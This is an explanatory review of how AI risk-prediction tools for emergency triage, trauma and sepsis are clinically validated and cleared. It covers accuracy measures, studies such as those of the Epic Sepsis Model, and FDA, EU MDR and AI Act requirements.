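# Clinical validation and regulatory clearance of AI for emergency triage and trauma decisions

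## What evidence an emergency risk prediction needs

Emergency departments, ambulance services and trauma centres can now use software that estimates a patient's risk of dying, bleeding heavily or having an undetected injury. Most of the newer tools rely on machine learning, in which a program fits a formula to the records of past patients and applies it to new ones. Clinical validation tests whether these predictions are accurate and whether acting on them helps patients. Regulatory clearance is permission to sell the tool, which in the United States comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The two overlap less than one might expect, because a maker can often get clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to one already on the market.

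Triage is sorting patients by how urgently they need care or by which hospital they should go to. Nurses do it when patients arrive at the emergency department, and paramedics do it at the roadside when they decide whether to pass the nearest hospital and drive to a trauma centre. Undertriage means rating a seriously injured patient as less urgent than they are, so the patient waits or is taken to a hospital that cannot operate. Overtriage means rating a mildly injured patient as more urgent than they are, which occupies a surgical team or a helicopter that someone else may need.

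Reducing undertriage tends to increase overtriage. A service that sent everyone to the trauma centre would have no undertriage, but it would also send many patients who didn't need to go. Weidman, Malakouti and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Trauma Triage Model for Critical Care Transport*, cite US national goals of at most 5% undertriage and at most 35% overtriage. In a review of AI in trauma care, *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) put undertriage with the usual guideline-based tools at 10% to 35%, well above the 5% goal. It exceeds 20% in patients over 65, whose pulse and blood pressure may not reveal a serious injury.

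### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose that 2,000 patients come in after accidents and 100 of them have the injury in question. A tool with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity would sort them like this:

| | Injured | Uninjured | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 380 | 475 |
| No alarm | 5 | 1,520 | 1,525 |
| All | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of injured patients whom the tool flags, here 95 of 100. Specificity is the share of uninjured patients whom it leaves unflagged, here 1,520 of 1,900. A doctor responding to an alarm needs to know how likely the patient is to be injured. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are injured, here 95 of 475, or one in five. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are uninjured, here 99.7%. That figure is high partly because 95% of all the patients were uninjured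 to begin with.

Predictive value depends on how common the condition is among the patients tested. In a clinic where only 20 of 2,000 patients have the injury, the same tool raises 19 true alarms and 396 false ones, so fewer than one in twenty alarms is correct. The likelihood ratio measures the tool's contribution separately from the patient mix. It is how many times as common a result is in patients with the condition as in those without it. An alarm goes off for 95% of injured patients and 20% of uninjured ones, a ratio of 4.75. When 100 of 2,000 patients are injured, the odds of injury before the test are 100 to 1,900, or 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.75 gives odds of 1 to 4 after an alarm, which is the one-in-five chance found earlier.

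Most tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more injured patients but also raises more false alarms. Researchers often avoid this choice by reporting the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random injured patient above a random uninjured one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

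Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. If a tool gives 200 patients a 10% risk, about 20 of them should turn out to be injured. Halving every predicted risk would keep the patients in the same order, so the AUC would not change. But a doctor who orders a scan for everyone above 6% would then send home patients whose real risk is 10%, because the tool would put their risk at 5%.

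### Development data

Researchers start with the records of patients whose outcomes are known, fit the model to most of them, and test it on the rest. This is called internal validation, and it shows little more than whether the inputs help predict the outcome.

Weidman and colleagues used monitor recordings from 2,809 trauma patients whom one medical transport service had carried to four trauma centres in the University of Pittsburgh's hospital system. They divided the first 15 minutes of care into 15,088 two-minute windows and trained a model to predict, for each window, whether the crew would go on to perform a lifesaving intervention, such as putting in a breathing tube or giving blood. The model had an AUC of 0.81. At the reported threshold, its specificity was 96% but its sensitivity was 26.8%, so it flagged roughly 240 of the 910 windows that were followed by an intervention and missed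 about 670.

These figures are compatible because interventions were rare. Only 6% of windows preceded one, and the researchers set the threshold so that the model would flag about the same share. When they counted by patient and used another threshold, sensitivity was 78.7% and specificity was 65.1%. That is 21.3% undertriage, four times the national goal, and 34.9% overtriage, just inside the limit. The 26.8% depends on the threshold and the unit of counting, so it would be unfair to quote it as a fixed property of the model. Readers could not have worked out either result from the AUC.

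The overall AUC also averages over very different tasks. It was 0.91 for airway procedures but 0.58 for bleeding control, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The outcome is based on records of which patients received an intervention, and a crew may treat someone who did not need it. The analysis also left out 1,197 otherwise eligible patients for lack of data, some of them because they were too badly hurt for the crew to record a signal.

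In South Korea, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2023) reached a far higher AUC, 0.9974, for predicting death in the emergency department. *An Artificial Intelligence Model for Predicting Trauma Mortality Among Emergency Department Patients* used the records of 6,536,306 injured patients from a registry of more than 400 hospitals. Of the model's 921 inputs, 878 were diagnosis codes, which a triage nurse does not yet have. A code for multiple rib fractures, for example, normally follows an examination or a scan. Statisticians call it leakage when a model learns from information that does not exist at the time of the decision, which makes its test results better than its performance in use. Yang and colleagues raise leakage as a possibility here but do not call it proven. Lee and colleagues maintain that all the inputs are available promptly after a portable X-ray or bedside ultrasound, but that is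 still later than triage.

The paper's own comparison suggests that the codes mattered very little, since the AUC without them was still 0.9965. A more likely explanation for the high AUC is that the task was easy. Only 6,351 patients (0.1%) died, and staff had recorded 78% of them as unresponsive, compared with 0.1% of the survivors. The ordinary Korean triage scale, which involves no AI, reached an AUC of 0.94. The study counted patients who died later, on a ward or in intensive care, as survivors. Because deaths were so rare, a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 98.9% still mean that only about one alarm in thirteen is correct.

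### External validation and the Epic Sepsis Model

External validation means testing the finished model on patients from places or periods not used to build it. It can show that the model depends on local practices, such as how one hospital codes its diagnoses, which tests it orders and which fields its staff leave blank. It reveals more when the new setting differs more from the original one. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Performance of the National Field Triage Guidelines Using Machine Learning*, tested a model for severe injury on 508,703 patients outside the development set. As Yang and colleagues point out, these patients came from a later year of the same US registry. The AUC went from 0.751 to 0.750.

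The same review describes a Korean model for predicting death after injury that was also tested at an Australian site. Nine of the model's 21 inputs were missing altogether there, and six more were missing from about three-quarters of the records. The AUC was slightly lower, at 0.895 compared with 0.923 in the original testing, but with so few of the inputs present, it is hard to know whether this result reflects the full model's performance.

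The best-known case in this field is the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is the organ failure that can follow when the body overreacts to an infection. Epic Systems, which supplied electronic health records to 56% of US hospitals and health systems in 2021, released the model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had evaluated it adequately.

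In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's medical centre from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. Perhaps most damaging, the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the total) who had not received timely antibiotics, the group for whom an alert was most likely to make a difference.

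Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a member of the study team, attributed the lower accuracy found at Michigan to a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to the federal ones and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. A model that predicts sepsis when doctors recognise it can score well by detecting signs that they already suspect it, but it is then of little use to them. Singh criticised Epic for choosing a definition that matters less to hospitals and patients, but did not say its analysis was wrong.

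The Michigan result falls within a wide range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83 across several external validations.

### Silent prospective studies

Testing a model on old records cannot show whether the data it needs will arrive in time. In a silent prospective study, researchers run the model during live care but hide its output from the treating clinicians. This shows how well the model performs on the incomplete records available at the time, including overnight. Hiding the scores also prevents them from changing the care that later determines who counts as a case.

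Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained it on earlier records from Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based hospital group, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. The AUC was 0.89 by the definition of sepsis used in training, and 0.85 and 0.94 by two other common definitions. At one threshold, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, and 11.4% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis. Its scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

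Timing mattered here as well. Doctors who suspect sepsis often order a blood test for lactate. When Dutta and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they used the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics as the cutoff, so the size of the problem depends on which action is treated as the first sign of suspicion. This is better evidence about timing than the Korean registry model offers, because the researchers tested the effect of removing the late information.

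Testing a model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, prevents the alerts from influencing the outcome being predicted. In a second large test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems where the new version was already sending alerts. They counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt both, and so help to make itself correct. They checked for this effect and found that sepsis rates had stayed at their historical levels, which is reassuring but does not rule it out.

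With that caveat, the second version is clearly better than the first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. False alarms remain the main burden. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms. Triage happens in the first hour, but on Epic's advice the researchers ignored scores from that hour if no blood count had come back, which removed 9.8% to 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the system.

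### Clinicians, then patients

A silent study can't show how clinicians will respond to alerts, because they don't receive any. They may ignore the alerts, trust ones that are wrong, or have already spotted the problem. Testing this requires a study in which clinicians use the tool. Yang and colleagues describe one from a US academic centre, where researchers evaluated software that flags bleeding inside the skull on 9,954 head CT scans. The software on its own had 87.8% sensitivity and 94.3% specificity. The radiologists were already good at the task, and working with the software made them no more accurate. Reports on scans with bleeding were no faster, taking 149.9 minutes on average with the software and 147.1 without it.

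The last stage is a trial of patient outcomes, ideally one that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the tool. Even if clinicians become faster or more accurate, patients may fare no better, because the harmful delay occurs elsewhere in their care or because no treatment would have helped. Such trials are scarce, but the same review cites a single-centre randomized trial of a sepsis prediction system, in which 8.96% of patients died in hospital with the system and 21.3% without it. Patients in the first group also went home sooner, after 10.3 days instead of 13.0. A difference in deaths that large with a P value of 0.018 implies a small trial, and no multicentre trial has confirmed the result. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that alerts more than halve deaths.

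### How many devices have reached the last stage

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial. Three had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred, such as death, major illness or the ability to function in daily life. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, only three had a registered trial of any kind. Most of the trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for benefit, and three-quarters enrolled 500 people or fewer.

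The number 3 may be an undercount because of how the team searched. They used software to extract trial registration numbers from the summaries that the FDA publishes for cleared devices, then looked for papers linked to those registrations. They also ran an automated search of PubMed, the index of medical papers, for device names alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Some FDA summaries were not accessible in full, and a trial that began after clearance might never appear in one. Hospitals often evaluate products after buying them, and the search could easily miss that work. It could also miss unregistered studies, makers' unpublished studies, and trials that recorded deaths as a secondary outcome. There is also an error toward overcounting, since the team's own breakdown classes four of the 34 trials as retrospective.

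The count is therefore closer to a minimum than a complete tally, and without a comparison group of ordinary devices it cannot show that AI devices have weaker evidence than other medical technology. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge this. But even if they had missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, the true share would be about 2%.

### Reporting and bias guidelines

Researchers have agreed on guidelines for most of these stages. TRIPOD+AI sets out what a paper should report when it develops or tests a prediction model. PROBAST+AI helps readers of such papers judge the quality of a model, the risk of bias in its results, and whether it applies to the patients they have in mind. Its questions cover the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, so a reviewer using it should notice if a model relies on a diagnosis code that arrives after triage. DECIDE-AI covers reports of early,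 small-scale use in the clinic, including safety problems and how people work with the tool. CONSORT-AI covers reports of randomized trials.

All four are research standards, not laws. A journal can require them, but a manufacturer can ignore them without breaking FDA rules. Good reporting also doesn't ensure that a model is good. Weidman and colleagues followed the AI version of TRIPOD and Lee and colleagues followed the original, but neither team had tested its model on outside patients. Lee's team had still put its model on a public website, where anyone can enter a patient's details and get a probability of death.

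## US law: when a prediction is a medical device, and how it is cleared

A maker has to show the FDA evidence only if its software is a medical device. That depends on the software's intended use, meaning the maker's statement of what it does and for which patients, users and decisions. Software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is normally a device. But in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition, so makers can sell it without FDA review.

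### The four criteria

Software has to meet all four of Congress's criteria to escape regulation:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
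4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the consulting firm Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The current version, dated January 29, 2026, replaced one from January 6, which had replaced one from September 2022. Guidance is not law, so a maker may interpret the criteria differently but risks a dispute with the agency.

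Software companies complained that the FDA had read the exemption too narrowly in the 2022 version, and in February 2023 an industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the agency to withdraw it. The FDA refused in January 2025. A year later, it loosened some of the positions it had defended, without asking for public comment, as the law firm Epstein Becker & Green recounts in *Stranger Things* (National Law Review, 2026).

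The largest change concerns software that gives a risk score or a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA said that giving a risk score, or one recommendation instead of a list of options, made software a device. It has now deleted the sentence about risk scores. It also says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse this policy. The two lawyers generally favour lighter rules for low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores that have not been properly validated could harm patients. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

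### Images, signals and patterns

Software that analyses a medical image is a device, even if its output is harmless and it meets the other three criteria. The FDA's main explanation is that it has regulated such products for many years and Congress left them under its control. CT, X-ray, ultrasound and MRI images all count, as does a picture taken for another purpose if the software analyses it for a medical one. Measuring a structure or enhancing the picture is enough to make the software a device, so a maker cannot avoid regulation by stopping short of a diagnosis.

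The FDA treats a radiologist's written report differently from the scan itself because it regards the report as medical information. It does not enforce the device rules for software that drafts a summary and suggests a diagnosis from the radiologist's findings. The FDA would regulate the same software if it analyzed the scan to produce those findings.

Vital signs may or may not count as a pattern, depending on how they are measured. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal, and says that routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters generally do not form one. It acknowledges a continuum and gives examples instead of a cutoff. Hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings are a pattern, even when the software takes them from the patient's record. So are glucose readings every 30 minutes and a day's series of tests for troponin, a blood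 marker of heart damage. But software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests intravenous fluids is exempt if the clinician can review the basis for the suggestion. The FDA does regulate software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily heart rate and oxygen readings, but not because the readings form a pattern.

These examples put the boundary somewhere between hourly and daily. In *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026), the law firm Polsinelli says the FDA may now be less likely to find a pattern in measurements that are not truly continuous, because the agency deleted a statement about the importance of sampling frequency. That seems optimistic, since the hourly example remains and the FDA still gives sampling frequency as its reason in two others. A tool that uses the repeated vital signs of a patient waiting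 in an emergency department would probably be analysing a pattern.

### Urgent decisions

In 2022 the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the criterion on recommendations. Critics replied that Congress had written nothing about time. The agency removed most of this language on January 6, 2026, and deleted a leftover reference in a correction on January 29.

The FDA still considers urgency, now mainly under the independent review criterion. According to the guidance, software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which it says increases when people must act urgently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency's only citation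 for this is a 2004 aeronautics paper, and that physicians routinely make urgent decisions. One old paper from another field is weak evidence, but the FDA's argument that clinicians lack time to check the software does not depend on it.

In the FDA's examples, software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test is something the agency does not intend to regulate. If the software uses the same inputs to predict an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will oversee it as a device. The agency also does not intend to regulate software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but it will regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care. Software that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain can go unregulated, but not if it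 does so for acute back pain after an injury. An algorithm that reads a radiologist's report and indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient is also a device, even though it does not analyze the scan itself.

Lawyers and consultants disagree about how much changed in January. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes a significant shift in digital health regulation, and Epstein Becker & Green lists the deletion of the time-critical language among the FDA's main edits. Covington calls the edits "surgical" and says the overall approach is unchanged. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says urgent tools are still excluded. Polsinelli says only that they are still more likely to be devices.

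For emergency software, the view that little has changed is the stronger one, because the FDA's statement about time-sensitive tasks is categorical. The agency treats predictions of an event within 24 hours as too urgent and accepts predictions over 90 days, but Gonzalez and Newberger find no answer for periods in between. Cooley describes the rule as covering recommendations that need a response within 24 hours, whereas the FDA's own example concerns when a heart attack might happen.

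### Three invented tools

Suppose a nurse enters one set of vital signs for a patient who has just arrived after a car crash, and a score estimates the chance of major bleeding in the next few hours. The score is a device because staff must act on it within minutes, even though a single set of vital signs is ordinary medical information and not a pattern. A maker could argue that doctors can review the score independently, since checking a sum of five numbers takes seconds. That is a reasonable reading of the statute, but the FDA's guidance leaves little room for it. APPRAISE-HRI, a real bleeding-risk score for trauma triage, went through FDA clearance.

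Now suppose the software continuously reads the same patient's heart rate and oxygen level from a monitor. It is still a device because its purpose is urgent, and now also because it analyses a pattern. If its purpose were less urgent, such as planning rehabilitation next month, the second reason would still make it a device.

The third tool builds a model of the patient's brain from a head scan and estimates the strain caused by a blow, meaning how much the tissue deformed relative to its original size. It analyses a medical image, so it is a device even when the decision isn't urgent. The FDA's closest example is software that uses CT images to estimate fractional flow reserve, a measure of how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. The agency classes that software as a device because it analyses an image and gives a specific diagnostic output. Asking a radiologist to type in the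 skull's dimensions might avoid the image rule, but the maker would also have to show, from well-understood and accepted sources, that those dimensions are relevant to the patient's care. An emergency version would still be a device because the decision is urgent.

### 510(k), premarket approval and De Novo

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. General controls apply to all three and include registration, manufacturing standards, truthful labelling and reports of injuries. Class II devices pose moderate risk and may also be subject to special controls, which are requirements the FDA sets for a whole type of device, such as specified performance tests. Class III is for devices with the highest risk.

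Most class II devices need 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device law. The maker compares its device with a predicate device, a product already legally on the market. The application covers intended use, technology and software testing, with clinical data where the comparison or the special controls require them. The FDA decides whether both products have the same intended use. If their technology differs, it also decides whether the differences raise new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions, and whether the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. If satisfied, the FDA declares the products substantially equivalent and the maker can start selling. The FDA does not have to find that patients do better with the device than without it.

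A new kind of device has no predicate, so it falls into class III by default. It then usually goes through premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical studies. The FDA reviews that evidence and the manufacturing, then approves or refuses the device.

De Novo classification is the alternative for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device. A maker can request it after the FDA rejects a 510(k) for lack of equivalence, or directly if it concludes that no suitable predicate exists. The maker submits its test results and describes the device's risks and how to control them. If the FDA decides that general controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, it places the new type in class I or II. Later makers can then use the first device as a predicate.

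Before applying by any route, a maker can ask the FDA for feedback through a pre-submission, which contains a description of the device, a study plan and specific questions. The FDA responds in writing, in a meeting or both. For a risk prediction, the useful questions are which patients to enrol, who decides whether a patient really had the condition, and how accurate the tool must be. Finding out about the FDA's objections before the study is much cheaper than finding out afterwards. The feedback does not guarantee clearance.

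Breakthrough designation is for devices that could more effectively treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. The device must also meet one other criterion, such as having no approved alternative. The maker gets more contact with reviewers and priority review, but the device must meet the same legal standard for clearance or approval.

### Sepsis ImmunoScore

Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, was the first AI sepsis tool that the FDA authorized. MedTech Dive reported at the time that hospitals were already using other early-warning tools for sepsis that the FDA had not reviewed. Prenosis applied through the De Novo pathway. The FDA received the request on May 5, 2023, and granted it on April 2, 2024, after 333 days, although the law sets a limit of 120 days.

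ImmunoScore estimates whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Its intended use is limited to patients with a blood culture order whom a clinician already suspects of having sepsis. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reports that Prenosis trained the model on 2,366 patients and validated it on 746 others at three independent hospital sites, where three physicians judged who had sepsis. The AUC was 0.81 by majority verdict and 0.84 by unanimous verdict. The target was an AUC above 0.75, which the model met narrowly, since the 95% confidence interval for the majority-verdict figure was 0.76 to 0.86 and its lower end was just above the target.

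This is external validation, which many published triage models lack, but it does not show that the score helps patients. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues report in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* that the score also correlated with length of stay, intensive care use and mechanical ventilation, but they describe better outcomes only as a potential benefit.

The special controls in the FDA's 2024 order apply to every later device of this type. The maker must test the software on a representative group of patients, using data of the quality hospitals are likely to have, and must keep the test data separate from the training data. It has to justify how it decided who had sepsis, report measures such as sensitivity and specificity, and break down the results by hospital and demographic group. It must also test what happens when inputs are missing and show that the intended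 users can interpret the output correctly. After the product goes on sale, the maker has to monitor the software's accuracy in real use and tell users how well it is performing.

The FDA did not set a minimum accuracy for this type of device. Makers choose their own performance goals and justify them clinically. The order also does not require a silent prospective study or a trial of patient outcomes. It does require continued monitoring, which is a gain for hospitals. That requirement came six years after Epic released the first version of its sepsis model.

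### Bayesian Health's continuous monitor

Bayesian Health, a New York company, used ImmunoScore as the predicate for its own sepsis software. The FDA cleared it through a 510(k) on April 30, 2026, and the company announced the decision on May 12. Both products predict sepsis within 24 hours, and neither maker intends its software to be the sole basis for a decision. Otherwise they differ considerably, as the FDA's 2026 clearance documents show:

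| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture ordered | Adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis |
| Inputs | 22 patient measurements | 115, including medications, procedures and consult orders |
| Timing | One prediction | Updated within an hour of new data |
| Output | A score and one of four risk categories | A "Sepsis Risk High" flag |

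The FDA accepted these as the same intended use, which is generous, because finding sepsis among all patients is much harder than finding it among those already suspected of having it. In the company's announcement, Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, a Bayesian executive puts the share with sepsis at 2% to 4% in acute care and 20% to 40% among suspected cases. At 3% and 30%, for example, the continuous monitor needs a likelihood ratio of about 16 for one flag in three to be correct, while a tool for suspected cases needs only about 1.2. The special controls also required the new device to have clinical testing of its own, so similarity alone was not enough for clearance.

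The company supports its product with a 2022 study in *Nature Medicine* that covered 764,707 patient encounters at five hospitals, 17,538 of them with sepsis. It reports 82% sensitivity and a lead time of 5.7 hours, with physicians confirming one alert in three. The company says clinicians responded to 89% of the alerts. Patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alert in time.

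The study goes further than the ImmunoScore validation, because clinicians were using the software and the researchers counted deaths. But the 18% comes from comparing patients whose alerts got a prompt response with those whose alerts did not, and nobody assigned them to those groups at random. A doctor may respond faster when the illness is easier to recognise, or when the ward is quieter and all care is faster. The researchers can adjust only for differences they measured, so the figure does not establish how many deaths the software prevented.

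Bayesian also says that its product is the first cleared tool to flag sepsis before clinicians suspect it. This claim is harder to judge because the product's inputs include medications, procedures and consult orders, which can reflect a clinician's suspicion. The updated Epic model was less accurate when researchers counted only its scores from before the first lactate order. A similar test would show how much of Bayesian's accuracy depends on what the staff have already done.

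The most important limit for trauma care is in the description of the patient population. Bayesian has not validated the device in people admitted for trauma who are not yet stabilized, or in anyone who had surgery in the previous 90 minutes. An emergency department could therefore run an FDA-cleared sepsis monitor and still have no evidence about its alerts for a patient who has just arrived from a crash.

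The FDA's database shows that the agency received the application on March 6, 2025 and took 420 days to reach a decision, even though the device had breakthrough designation. This 510(k) took longer than the De Novo request it relied on. The company may have spent some of that time answering the FDA's questions.

### Changes after clearance

AI models need updating when patients, laboratory equipment or record-keeping change. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new 510(k), but a predetermined change control plan lets a maker get permission in advance. The plan lists the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and the likely effects on benefit and risk. Maynard Nexsen's *The AI in SaMD Trifecta* explains that the FDA reviews the plan with the original application, so the maker can carry out the authorized changes without applying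 again. The FDA published guidance on these plans for AI on December 4, 2024, and replaced it with a revised version on August 18, 2025 (Yoo, 2025).

Bayesian's clearance includes no such plan. If the company wants to retrain its model in a way that could significantly affect its safety or accuracy, it will have to go back to the FDA. The company must also review, approve and document smaller changes.

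The FDA has not finished its broader guidance on AI devices. In January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) announced a draft that covers what makers should include in their applications and how they should manage the software from design through maintenance. The final version was on the FDA's second-priority list for fiscal 2026. In October 2026 the agency moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The FDA also withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of medical software on January 7, 2026, as JD Supra notes. Three weeks later, the FDA's revised decision-support guidance still listed that document among existing policies.

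## European and UK rules for emergency triage software

In the European Union, triage software can fall under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021 and covers software with a medical purpose, with or without AI. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and regulates AI systems, medical or not, according to the risk they pose. Its main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, because EU legislators postponed them in July 2026. The UK has not adopted the AI Act. Separate UK bodies decide whether a device is safe to sell and whether the health service should use it.

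### Rule 11 and the clinical evaluation

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

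On a literal reading, almost every emergency triage tool belongs in class III, since a patient whom the software underrates can die in the waiting room. The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree on guidance, is less strict and also considers how much the decision depends on the software. In a critical situation, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, software that drives the next step in care is in class IIb, and software that only informs the clinician is in class IIa. The group's example of class III is image analysis that guides treatment in acute stroke. The same bleeding score for crash patients could therefore fall into different classes, depending on how the maker words its intended use.

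A notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a national authority, must review any product in class IIa or higher before the maker can sell it. Some older software is still on sale without this review. If the software was in class I under the previous EU rules and Rule 11 moved it to a higher class, the maker may have until the end of 2028 to comply, provided the maker applied to a notified body in time.

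Every maker must also supply a clinical evaluation, which for software has three parts. The maker of a bleeding score, for example, would have to show that the score is associated with major bleeding, that the program calculates it reliably from real inputs, and that the results are accurate for the intended patients and users. The MDR also requires evidence of clinical benefit, but its definition includes outcomes related to diagnosis. An accurate result can be enough, so a maker does not necessarily need a trial showing that fewer patients die.

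Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, a study of the device in people. A maker can avoid one by proving equivalence to a competitor's device, but only with a contract that gives it continuing access to the competitor's technical files. This is much harder than naming a predicate device in the United States, which requires no such contract.

### Two ways to be high-risk

AI can first be high-risk through product law. This applies if the AI is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I of the AI Act, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an independent assessment. The MDR is one of the listed laws, and its Rule 11 puts most diagnostic software in class IIa or above, where an independent assessment is required. Most diagnostic AI is therefore high-risk.

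The second route is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 5(d) covers AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It matters most for software that the product route doesn't cover, such as a dispatch program that isn't a medical device. Makers can usually exempt a system from Annex III by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's health, so a tool that scores individual patients is unlikely to qualify.

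A triage score in class IIa or above is high-risk by both routes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, addresses part of this overlap. The maker of such a tool follows the MDR's assessment procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it, so there is no separate assessment.

### What high-risk status adds

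Several of the AI Act's duties resemble ones that device makers already have:

| Duty | Already in device law | Added by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process over the product's life | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Data quality | Clinical data relevant to the intended patients | Rules for training and test data, including checks for bias |
| Human oversight | Design that reduces errors in use | Means for users to understand, override and stop the system |
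| Accuracy | Evidence of performance, plus software testing and security | Accuracy figures in the instructions and protection against attacks such as tampering with training data |
| Logging | No general requirement | Automatic records of the system's operation, kept for at least six months |
| Monitoring | A surveillance plan and clinical follow-up | A plan for checking continued compliance with the AI Act |

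The AI Act's risk management and monitoring duties mostly repeat the medical device rules, and a maker can add the AI items to its existing files. Incident reporting overlaps little because the AI Act requires separate reports for medical devices only when fundamental rights are breached, while makers report injuries through the device system.

The data duties would also require a maker to examine whether gaps in its dataset biased the model, and to address any bias. In the Pittsburgh study of trauma transport, for example, some badly hurt patients were missing from the data. The required logs would help a hospital work out after a death which score the nurse saw and whether an input was missing at the time.

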